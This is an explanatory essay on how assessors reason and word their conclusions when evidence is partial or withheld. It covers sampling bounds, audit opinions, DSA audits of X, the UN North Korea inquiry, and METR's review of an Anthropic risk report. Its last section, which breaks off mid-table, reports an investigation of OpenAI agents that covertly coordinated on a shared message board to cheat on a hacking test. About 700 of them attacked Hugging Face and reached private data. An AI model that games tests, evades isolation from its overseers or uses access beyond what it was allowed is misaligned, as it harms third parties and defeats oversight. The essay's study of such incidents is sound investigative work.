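Examining all 40 reachable deployments doubles the work and lowers the limit from 14 to ten. Gaining access to five more deployments and drawing 20 from the 45 lowers the limit to nine. An assessor who is short of time should therefore often negotiate for more access before checking more of what is already available. The organisation may prefer to offer more of what it has already opened, since a larger sample looks generous and takes little effort to provide.

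These figures are all based on a check that never misses a fault. If the check misses one unmonitored deployment in five, 20 clean checks can still rule out six or more unmonitored deployments among the 40, but no longer five, and the overall limit rises from 14 to 15. The effect is small here, but it would be large for a check that missed most faults.

### Worst-case bounds on the unseen part

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let u be the share of the whole that the assessor could not see, r the violation rate in the rest, and s the unknown rate in the unseen share. The overall rate is then (1 − u)r + us. Since s can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between two limits:

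lowest: (1 − u)r

highest: (1 − u)r + u

For the 50 deployments, u is 0.2 and r is at most 4 in 40, or 0.1. The highest overall rate is therefore (0.8 × 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.28, or 14 out of 50.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal analysis of such limits in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical imprecision comes from chance in which items are sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem remains however large the sample is, because the sampling cannot supply the missing evidence. The gap between the upper and lower limits equals the share of the whole that was not examined, so only more access, or an assumption about the unseen part, can narrow it.

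When only a small share of the whole is left unexamined, the lowest and highest possible figures for the whole are close enough together to be useful. If 99 per cent of households in a town truthfully report that they have had no burglary, the share of burgled households is at most 1 per cent. If only 10 per cent of households reply, and all of them truthfully report no burglary, the share could be as high as 90 per cent.

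In one poll, 54.4 per cent of those who named either Trump or Biden preferred Trump. Because nearly 99 per cent of the people called did not take part, the worst-case limits for Trump's support run from about 1 to 99 per cent. Dominitz and Manski propose publishing a total margin of error that allows for people who do not respond. When nothing is known about those people, the formula gives a margin of about 49 percentage points for this poll, compared with the published 2.8.

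An obvious objection is that nobody believes a poll is that uninformative. The statistician William Cochran, who had suggested a similar approach with two colleagues in 1954, later decided the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Pollsters do better by assuming that, among people of similar age, education and so on, those who answer resemble those who don't. Elections regularly, if imperfectly, test that assumption. Compliance assessors seldom get a similar test, because nobody later publishes the true number of violations.

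Manski accepts that assumptions can narrow the limits but warns that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Analysts usually assume that data are "missing at random", meaning that whether an item is missing is unrelated to its value. Manski considers this rarely credible outside ideal experiments. An assessor who treats the 20 deployments as a sample from all 50 makes essentially the same assumption, often without noticing.

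Whether it is reasonable to assume that the ten unexamined deployments resemble the rest depends on why the assessors could not reach them. If the assessors ran out of time while working through the list in random order, the ten are probably much like the others. If a power cut closed one building, they may differ a little. If ten teams refused to let the assessors in, the refusals might be related to the lack of monitoring, and the assumption is hard to defend.

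The assessors could also assume something about the ten without assuming that they are just like the other 40. If they had good reason to believe that at least half of the ten had monitoring, the overall limit would fall from 14 to nine. They should then publish both figures and the reason, so that a reader who rejects the assumption can use 14.

### Refuting a claim and confirming it

One confirmed violation, however the assessor found it, refutes the claim "we always comply", but a clean sample can't prove that claim. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, tells inspectors of plant shipments that sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent". Sampling can only show, with a stated degree of confidence, that the pest's prevalence is below a stated level. According to Meletis and colleagues, absolute proof would require a perfect test on every individual.

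In the deployment example, if the assessors had found one unmonitored deployment among their 20, the upper limit for the 40 would have risen only from four to six, a small change in the estimate of how widespread the problem is. But that one deployment would have disproved the claim that all 50 had monitoring, which until then was only unproven.

The assessors would have to examine 38 of the 40 deployments to be 95 per cent confident that none is unmonitored, so they might as well examine all 40. Organisations that want outsiders to confirm a claim by sampling should therefore claim less than perfect compliance. For instance, 59 random checks that find no violations are enough to support the claim "we comply in at least 95 per cent of cases" at 95 per cent confidence, however many cases there are.

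Assessors need to confirm that an apparent violation is real before they report that the developer's claim is false. A deployment with no monitoring log, for example, might have been switched off that week. Vets follow up a positive result in a supposedly disease-free herd for the same reason.

Organisations often accept that a violation happened but describe it as a one-off. Even if they are right, it disproves any claim that they always comply. Under IAASA's standard, an auditor may treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has made the auditor highly certain that it does not represent the rest. The rule is sensible because a random check is much more likely to find a common problem than a unique one.

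A clean sample is also less reassuring when fewer violations are enough to cause serious harm. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA's detection probability is the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. If a state had to falsify ten of 100 containers to obtain that much, inspectors who measured 20 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one false container. If one container held enough, their chance would be 20 per cent. The assessors of the 50 deployments also need to consider how many violations would cause serious harm, because a limit of four within reach is not very reassuring if a single unmonitored agent could do serious damage.

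### Random and targeted selection

Auditors do not always choose items at random. ISCA, the Singapore accountants' institute, observes that they tend to pick high-value or unusual items to increase their chance of finding errors. This is often the best use of a short visit. An assessor who wants to know whether anybody ignores the one-day rule on alerts is much more likely to find out by checking the 30 alerts that analysts closed within five seconds than by checking 30 random ones.

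Suppose the assessors find that nobody read 12 of those 30 alerts. They have refuted the claim that analysts read every alert, and can state that at least 12 of the 3,000 June alerts went unread. They cannot report that 40 per cent of the June alerts went unread, because they chose the 30 for looking suspicious. A critic of the company might quote the 40 per cent anyway, so the report should state how the assessors chose the alerts.

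A clean result from targeted selection is harder to interpret. If the assessors pick the 20 deployments they consider most likely to lack monitoring, and all 20 have it, this is some reason to think that the rest do too. Vets can quantify how strongly such a result supports that conclusion, using methods Stevenson describes, if they know how much more likely infection is in the groups they targeted. Assessors rarely know the equivalent about a company. Their result depends on how well they judge where problems occur, and a company that makes the same judgment can fix those places first.

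Samples collected without a plan can look random even when some parts of the population are more likely to be sampled than others. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* describes a national search for a tapeworm that foxes carry. Hunters supplied samples voluntarily, mostly from the south, where the animals are most numerous. The sample size calculation called for 383 samples, and the country collected 696, which met the legal requirement. But the calculation assumes that every animal has the same chance of selection, and the 313 extra samples do not correct for undersampling in areas where few people hunt.

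Sampling at regular intervals can also produce an unrepresentative sample. IAASA allows an auditor to take every 50th item, provided that the interval does not match a pattern in the list. For example, an assessor who starts on a Tuesday and checks alerts from every seventh day will never see the weekend shift. Taking a block of neighbouring items, such as all the alerts from one morning, is usually worse, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other.

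Assessors who have the time should examine both a random sample and a targeted one, and keep the results separate. They could draw 20 items at random to estimate how common a problem is, then choose ten more that look wrong. The assessors should make the random draw themselves, from a list the organisation can no longer change, and announce the selection as late as they can. If the organisation learns the selection a week early, it can fix those items and leave the rest as they were.

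### When shared systems justify a wider conclusion

Organisations often argue that the unexamined parts must be like the examined ones because the same system or the same managers run them all. This argument can be very good. For example, if every deployment sends its requests through one central program that records them, and no team can bypass it, a thorough test of that program is evidence about all 50 deployments, including the ten out of reach. The conclusion then depends on whether the program works and handles every deployment's requests, not on the sample of 20.

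The assessors can test both. They can set up a harmless deployment and try to bypass the program or turn off the recording with an ordinary engineer's permissions. They can look for traffic from the ten deployments in the program's records, which may be available even though the deployments are not. They can also examine past breakdowns. If recording failed in March for three teams and continued for everyone else, those teams' deployments depend on something local that the central test would not detect.

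Common management is a weaker reason to extend a finding than a common system, because two teams under one director may follow the same policy differently. In the earlier example, the five unlisted deployments belonged to the same company as the other 50, but none of the five had monitoring.

Statisticians measure how alike the members of a group are with the intracluster correlation. At 1, all members of a group are the same, so one member is enough to describe the others. At 0, they are no more alike than members of different groups. Stevenson gives an example in which an aid project wants to know how many households still use its cooking stoves. The correlation within villages is 0.20, and researchers visit all 75 households in each village they select. The sample has to be larger than a simple random one by a factor called the design effect:

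design effect = 1 + (75 − 1) × 0.20 = 15.8

Visiting 75 households in one village gives about as much information about the province as visiting five households chosen at random across it, because the neighbours mostly give the same answers. Similarly, an assessor who visits one well-run team and checks all 15 of its deployments has learned a lot about that team but rather little about the company.

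The assessors cannot measure this correlation from a perfectly clean sample, because nothing in it varies. They have to measure something related that does vary, such as how long each deployment goes between software updates. If the intervals are similar under one manager and differ from those under other managers, management probably does affect how staff run the deployments. Extending this from updates to monitoring would still require a further argument.

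When every group is missing some evidence, assessors can also check whether the groups could share a common rate. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients' survival rates can be placed only between 40 and 70 per cent, 20 and 60 per cent, and 50 and 100 per cent, because some data are missing. If all three have the same true rate, it must be between 50 and 60 per cent, where the ranges overlap. If the ranges had not overlapped, the rates could not all have been the same. Overlap does not prove that the rates are equal, because wide ranges will often overlap by chance.

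A shared cause can justify extending a bad finding to unexamined items, just as it can a good one. IAASA notes that errors often have a common feature, such as a location or period of time, and that the auditor may then decide to identify every item with that feature and extend the checks to them. If both wrong notes among the 60 alerts came from the night shift, the assessors should check more night-shift alerts before reporting an average for June. If a fault in the central program had stopped it from recording anything on Sundays, the assessors could report that gap for all 50 deployments, including the ten they had been unable to reach.

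## How conclusions are worded when evidence is limited or refused

Once assessors have worked out how far their evidence extends, they have to state the result in a sentence or two, which is all many readers will see of their work. Accountants use standard phrases for this so that readers who know them can tell roughly how much checking supports a conclusion, but most readers don't know them.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

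The IAASB's standard for accountants, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), offers two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means the assessor has reduced the risk of wrongly endorsing a claim to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance leaves a greater risk because the assessor does less work, though the work must still raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The standard sets no percentages for either. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of large online platforms, describes reasonable assurance as "high but not absolute". Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels, for reviews of AI developers.

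Suppose an auditor checks a company that promises to close every departing employee's computer account within one working day. With reasonable assurance, the auditor can write, "In our opinion, the company complied with its rule in all material respects." With limited assurance, the sentence becomes, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company did not comply in all material respects." The words "in all material respects" allow for exceptions too small to affect a reader's decisions. A company that closed three of 1,000 accounts late could therefore receive either conclusion, even though it broke its promise to close every account on time.

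The limited conclusion is weaker because it describes what the auditor noticed. It would be true of an auditor who spent one afternoon with the personnel director, and even of one who did no work at all. How much it tells the reader depends on how likely the work was to expose a violation. Let c be the probability, before the check, that the company complies, and d the probability that the check would expose a violation if there were one. If the check never raises a false alarm, then after a check that found nothing:

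probability that the company complies = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d))

A more thorough check raises the probability by more, whatever the starting figure. If c is 80 per cent and the auditor only held a few interviews, with a d of 30 per cent, the probability rises to 85 per cent. With a thorough examination and a d of 95 per cent, it rises to 99 per cent. If d is zero, it stays at 80 per cent, but the auditor could still truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention.

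Limited assurance costs less and is often good enough, so buying it is not improper. But a press release that says auditors "confirmed" the company's compliance misleads readers. Readers of the original report can avoid this mistake by reading the summary of the auditor's procedures, which gives some idea of d.

### No violation found, no violation, and no way to tell

"No violation was found" describes the result of a search, whereas "there was no violation" describes the organisation's conduct. "Compliance could not be determined" means the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion either way.

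If the auditor asks for the log of closed accounts and learns that the company has deleted it, the auditor should report that compliance could not be determined. Writing that no violation was found would be accurate but misleading, because without the log the auditor had almost no chance of finding a late closure. If the log exists, and the auditor compares it with an independent record of every departure and finds no late closures, the auditor can write that the company complied.

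Finding no violations supports a claim of compliance only if the search would probably have found any that existed. This is why the IAEA reserves its broader conclusion for states with an Additional Protocol. "We found no evidence of late closures" is particularly bad wording because an auditor could truthfully write it whether they had a complete log or no log at all.

### ISA 705 as a decision procedure

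IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* gives financial auditors a procedure for choosing between these statements. Its wording is widely used, and a recent national edition is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), revised in May 2026. The procedure comes down to three questions:

1. Did the auditor obtain enough good evidence to reach a conclusion?
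2. Are the errors that the auditor found material, meaning large enough to affect readers' decisions? If evidence is missing, could undetected errors be material?
3. Are those errors, or could they be, pervasive?

Errors are pervasive if they are not confined to particular parts of the accounts, if they make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or if they concern a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding.

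The same reasoning applies to other claims, with violations in place of accounting errors. In the next table, the company had 1,000 leavers last year: 600 in Britain, 300 in Poland and 100 in Germany. The auditor has decided that more than 50 late closures would be material.

| What happened | Opinion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor saw all the records and found 12 late closures | Unmodified | The company complied in all material respects |
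| The auditor saw all the records and found 70 late closures, all in Germany | Qualified | Except for the effects of the late closures in Germany, the company complied |
| The auditor saw all the records and found 400 late closures across all three countries | Adverse | The company did not comply |
| A fire destroyed the German records, and the rest showed no problem | Qualified | Except for the possible effects of the missing German records, the company complied |
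| The company lost the only log of closures, which covered all three countries | Disclaimer | We do not express an opinion |

Auditors give a qualified opinion for both a confined violation and a confined gap in the evidence. The word "possible" is the main sign that the problem was a gap in the evidence. A reader who misses it may think that the German office broke the rule, when the auditor could not check because the office's files had burned. The standard rejects the phrase "subject to" in a qualified opinion as not "sufficiently clear or forceful".

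It sets no numerical limit for "pervasive". The auditor in the example treated the missing records for 100 of 1,000 leavers as a confined problem. But if everyone who could open customers' private data worked in Germany, the missing records would concern the accounts that readers care about most. The auditor would then have a good argument for a disclaimer, though another competent auditor might still choose a qualified opinion.

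An auditor who disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts has to replace "we have audited" with "we were engaged to audit". The auditor also cannot give a clean opinion on one item in the same accounts, even if they have good evidence on it, because readers might take this as reassurance about the rest. The IAEA accepted that risk with its split conclusion about Iran, but its readers are mostly governments with specialists who will notice the difference, whereas a company's shareholders may not.

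An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still report any other matter they know of that would have changed the opinion. Otherwise a company could hide an error by withholding so much evidence that the auditor had to disclaim.

### When management imposes the limit

Management can reverse its own refusal, unlike the loss of records in a fire, so ISA 705 adds some steps when management restricts the work after the audit has begun. An example would be the company's personnel director refusing to release the German files.

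The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board, unless all the board members are also managers, and looks for the evidence elsewhere. For example, a server in London might hold the German login records. If these show when the accounts closed, the auditor no longer has a limitation to report.

An auditor who cannot get enough evidence because files are missing considers what errors could have gone undetected. If their possible effects are material but confined, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the effects could be pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where this is practical and legal, and must otherwise disclaim an opinion. Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors already found that would have changed the opinion.

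Withdrawal protects the auditor's reputation, but it can leave outside readers with no report and no explanation. The standard notes that the auditor may have a duty to inform regulators or the owners, depending on the jurisdiction. It also allows an auditor who has nearly finished to complete what is possible, disclaim an opinion and explain the restriction before withdrawing, which is usually more useful to the public.

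Under this procedure, a refusal alone does not lead to an adverse opinion, because an adverse opinion requires sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong. Management's refusal may still affect how the auditor assesses the risk of fraud. If the personnel director has kept an auditor away from the German files, the auditor has good reason to check the Polish ones more carefully.

### An audit of X that could not conclude on ten obligations

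Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. For each obligation, the Commission's regulation allows the auditor to conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and all three require reasonable assurance. The regulation has no label for an obligation on which the auditor could not reach a conclusion, but the auditor must explain what prevented one. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires this explanation. Audit firms use their own term for these cases, "disclaimer of opinion", which KPMG's (2025) comparison of the audits lists beside the legal categories.

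BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) shows how confusing the result can be. BDO, an accounting firm, audited the social network X for the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, and divided 75 requirements as follows:

- It reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51.
- For 14, X reported that nothing had happened in the period to trigger the obligation, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes.
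- On ten, it could not conclude, because the European Commission was investigating X for possible breaches of them.

BDO explained that it did not have the documents behind the Commission's investigation, so it could not identify every risk to X's compliance or design suitable tests.

BDO then called its overall opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)", while stating that without the ten open obligations the result would have been "positive with comments". In the same paragraph, it wrote that it lacked sufficient evidence to form a conclusion on whether X's systems complied, which is how an auditor words a disclaimer. Under the regulation, an overall "negative" requires at least one obligation on which the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform failed to comply. BDO had reached no such conclusion, but anyone who reads only the label will think it had found a failure. Many readers probably do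 go by the label, since *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the platforms' risk assessments and audits as lengthy and often hard to understand.

It is also doubtful that BDO had to leave all ten open. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice of leaving obligations open to guidance from an industry group of audit firms, which tells members in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation the Commission is investigating. In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to civic debate or public health. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold relevant evidence. Albert thinks the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts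 them.

X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow this guidance. It reached negative conclusions on some of X's risk duties, where it had found failures, although the Commission was already investigating those duties. For example, FTI found gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation system, and X did not produce a separate assessment of data-related risks that it claimed to have made. But FTI gave no conclusion on X's duty to preserve the documents behind its risk assessments, because it could not verify that X had kept them.

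FTI's approach seems better. An auditor has reason to withhold a positive conclusion when the Commission's files might contain evidence that an apparently compliant platform has broken the law. Those files are much less likely to contain evidence that X had done an analysis that X itself could not produce.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros for breaching transparency obligations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, X's corrective plan covers its advertisement database and researchers' access to public data. Both were among the matters BDO had left open, so it would have been wrong to read "could not conclude" as "no violation" in either case.

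### The UN commission on North Korea

In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry on North Korea, led by Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge. North Korea rejected the inquiry and never let the commissioners in, and China did not allow them to visit its side of the border. So the commissioners had to report on prison camps that they could see only in satellite images.

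The commission heard more than 80 witnesses at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and held more than 240 confidential interviews because many people feared for relatives still in North Korea. It invited North Korean officials to take part in the hearings but received no reply.

The commission wanted at least one credible first-hand account, independently supported by at least one other credible source, to make a finding about a particular incident. To find a pattern of conduct, it wanted several first-hand accounts that were consistent with the rest of its material. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe that something had happened, meaning a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead a reasonable and prudent person to believe it.

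The UN commission on North Korea used a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court needs to convict someone. That standard suited its job, which was to establish what had probably happened and whether it called for prosecution. In February 2014 the commission reported that the North Korean authorities had committed crimes against humanity and were still committing them, and it recommended that the Security Council refer the matter to the International Criminal Court.

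The witnesses were far from random. Most North Koreans who escape come from the provinces near China, and those the state has treated worst have the strongest reasons to flee. This would make any estimate of how many North Koreans had suffered torture unreliable. It matters much less to a finding that guards tortured prisoners in a particular camp, because the witnesses don't have to be typical for their accounts to be true.

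The commission had information suggesting that the authorities killed Christians in the 1950s and 1960s, but it did not conclude that this was genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group as such. Without North Korea's archives, it could not tell whether the authorities had wanted to destroy Christians physically or to crush organised religion by violence. It also heard allegations that chemical and biological weapons were tested on disabled people, which it did not confirm and left for further investigation. It gave no exact death toll for the 1990s famine, stating only that at least hundreds of thousands had died.

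In January 2015 Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known public witness, admitted that parts of his account of the camps were wrong, including where and when some events happened. North Korea used this to attack the whole report. But the commission's findings about the camps did not depend on him, because it had based them on testimony from many former prisoners and guards.

### Whether a refusal counts as evidence

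North Korea's refusal to admit the commission makes it natural to ask what the government was hiding. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, a conclusion that withheld evidence would have harmed whoever withheld it. The argument for drawing one has four premises:

1. The organisation has the evidence and is free to show it.
2. It has a good idea of what the evidence would show.
3. If the evidence were favourable, the organisation would usually show it.
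4. If the evidence were unfavourable, the organisation would usually withhold it.

If all four are true, organisations that violate the rules refuse more often than those that comply, so a refusal makes it more likely that an organisation is violating the rules.

The first premise fails when privacy law or a contract with a customer forbids disclosure. The second fails when managers don't know what is in their own files. For example, a developer that has never searched for unregistered AI deployments cannot be hiding the ones a search would find. The fourth is fairly safe to assume, though a careless organisation may open files that prove its own violation.

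The third premise is the hardest to defend, because a company may have reasons to withhold even favourable evidence. The evidence may contain trade secrets, or reveal monitoring rules that an attacker could avoid. The company's lawyers may warn that disclosure to an assessor will weaken its position in a lawsuit. Managers may also distrust the assessor, or worry that if they agree once, every later assessor will expect the same access.

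The strength of the inference therefore depends on how often compliant organisations refuse too:

odds of violation after a refusal = odds before × (share of violators who refuse / share of compliant organisations who refuse)

Suppose that one organisation in ten violates the rule and 80 per cent of violators refuse. If 20 per cent of compliant organisations also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 10 to 31 per cent, so the organisation is still more likely to be compliant than not. If only 2 per cent of compliant organisations refuse, the probability rises to 82 per cent, and if 70 per cent refuse, it rises only to 11 per cent.

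Nobody knows these shares exactly, but assessors can learn something about them by making the same request to several organisations. If eleven of twelve developers open their monitoring logs, the twelfth needs a good explanation for refusing, whereas refusals from all twelve mostly reflect what is normal in the industry.

An assessor can also test the reason given for a refusal. If a developer cites customers' privacy, the assessor can offer to read the files with customers' names removed, or to send someone the customers trust. A developer that rejects every arrangement that would meet its objection probably has another reason, though that reason could still be cost or distrust.

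In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice dealt with evidence that Britain could not gather and evidence that it refused to produce. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 men. Because Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, the court allowed it to rely more freely on indirect evidence, but only if the inferences left no reasonable doubt. The court held Albania responsible because Albania had watched the channel so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. Britain refused to produce some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the conduct of the British ships already showed.

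If assessors never held a refusal against anyone, an organisation with something to hide would refuse access, because it would prefer "compliance could not be determined" to "the organisation did not comply". Compliant organisations would also have less reason to open their files. The platform audits already create a similar incentive. After FTI's critical report, X hired BDO, whose industry group's guidance was public, and Albert argues that X could expect the new auditor to withhold its opinions.

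In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this incentive can reverse when readers draw unfavourable conclusions from silence. Suppose that five developers have 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 unmonitored deployments, and that readers assume each silent developer has the average number among the silent ones. If all five are silent, readers assume 10, so the developers with 0 and 5 gain by opening their files. The average for the other three is 15, so the developer with 10 opens its files. The average for the last two is 17.5, so the developer with 15 does the same, and readers can work out that the remaining one has 20.

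This works only if it is easy for developers to open their files, the assessor is reliable, and readers notice which developers have stayed silent. If a contract prevents a developer with no unmonitored deployments from opening its files, readers will wrongly assume the worst about it.

A better way to deter refusal is to punish it as a separate offence. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses to give a sample generally faces the same four-year ban as one who deliberately took a banned steroid, and nobody has to claim that the athlete who refused took anything. The European Commission's regulation similarly requires platforms to give auditors the data, staff and premises they need without undue delay, so refusing can break the rules whatever the data would have shown.

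Political pressure can have a similar effect. In October 2014, while UN members were discussing whether to call for North Korea's referral to the International Criminal Court, North Korean diplomats suggested that a UN human rights expert might visit if members dropped the reference to the court. North Korea later withdrew the offer, but it had shown that it could allow access when the consequences of refusing became serious enough.

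A refusal can therefore be evidence of a violation, but it is rarely enough to report one. Suppose the developer with 50 deployments keeps the assessors out of ten, citing contracts with customers, and also refuses to let them inspect those ten with the customers' data removed. The assessors could write, "We could not determine whether these ten deployments have monitoring. The developer refused an arrangement that would have met its stated concern, and we consider this a reason to investigate further." A reader who thinks the assessors are too suspicious can still rely on the first sentence.

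### An unsupported conclusion that may still be true

A developer can also share its evidence and still not adequately support its conclusion. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. Its main reason was that the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that a model that could not automate AI research was unlikely to automate, for instance, dangerous biology. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

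METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent. The survey's introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of ability, which could have influenced their answers.

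Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five, but not the employees whose answers implied low risk, to clarify what they meant. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that this counted a missing answer as a "no". The accurate statement was that 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent and the sixteenth's view was unknown. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

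The reasoning also had a gap, because Opus 4.6 might greatly speed up AI research even if it could not fully automate it. METR gives the example of AI systems that run and analyse all the experiments while people choose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. The public had also used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR rated the reasoning for each main claim separately from its agreement with the claim. It recorded "significant issues" with the reasoning for the claim about overall risk but still marked "agree". It marked "uncertain" on whether showing that the model could not fully automate research was enough to call the risk low.

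A reviewer who writes that a report does not support its conclusion is judging the argument, not claiming that the conclusion about the model is false. METR recorded both its agreement with the conclusion and its criticism of the argument. Readers might have thought the survey was good enough if METR had recorded only its agreement, or that the model was dangerous if it had recorded only its criticism.

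The two statements are harder to separate when the conclusion is about risk. METR wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low. It could have disagreed without any sign that the model was dangerous. Anyone who calls a risk "very low" claims to have good grounds for ruling out the danger, and a survey that cannot distinguish 1 per cent from 45 per cent doesn't provide them.

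The months of uneventful public use came after Anthropic had released the model, so they could not have informed the decision to release it. METR's agreement covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR states that it does not apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that relied on the same kind of survey for a new and more capable model would have the same weak argument, without months of public use to make up for it.

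## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

METR's reviews of Anthropic examined a developer's argument about its own model. In the summer of 2026, two of METR's staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated an incident at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives enough detail about its terms, data and methods for a reader to test many of its conclusions against the evidence.

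From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board inside a shared software store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored. They reached private databases and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

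### The agreed questions and the agreed period

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, paraphrased here:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release or internal use?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What were their key actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
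- Did separate copies of the models collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to the misconduct?

None of these questions is about whether OpenAI broke a law or its own safety framework. The investigation therefore had no criteria for judging compliance, so nobody can fairly cite it as a finding that OpenAI complied or failed to comply with any rule.

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigation's scope excluded three other questions from METR's post: whether the misconduct belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies.

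OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Virtually all of the evidence dates from 7 July or later, and only one transcript comes from the first 11 of the 18 days. OpenAI attested that the investigators were not missing any critical steps from the days in between. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the work a day after publication in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gave the period that OpenAI had defined as 7 to 13 July. This differs from the agreed terms but describes the evidence more accurately.

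OpenAI has said that agents have used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI gave the investigators message board records up to 19 July, but the investigators ended their graphs at 13 July.

Both sides agreed to these exclusions beforehand and the report declares them, so they are not scope limitations. The investigators could still answer the question about the order of events in the attack without knowing what happened on 16 July. They did face a scope limitation on the seventh question, because they could not run the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The obvious way to test whether an impossible task caused the misconduct is to give the same model a possible task and compare the results.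 OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI could presumably have restored the model for a supervised test.

The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They could ask for data but could not look directly into OpenAI's infrastructure. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The report opens with a statement about whether the redactions mattered.

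According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, to run the models involved, obtain complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The investigators got the interviews and, eventually, most of the relevant transcripts, but not the main model or the training data. METR had also written that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report clearly comes from a narrower investigation.

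### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice. Their evidence and their understanding changed each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
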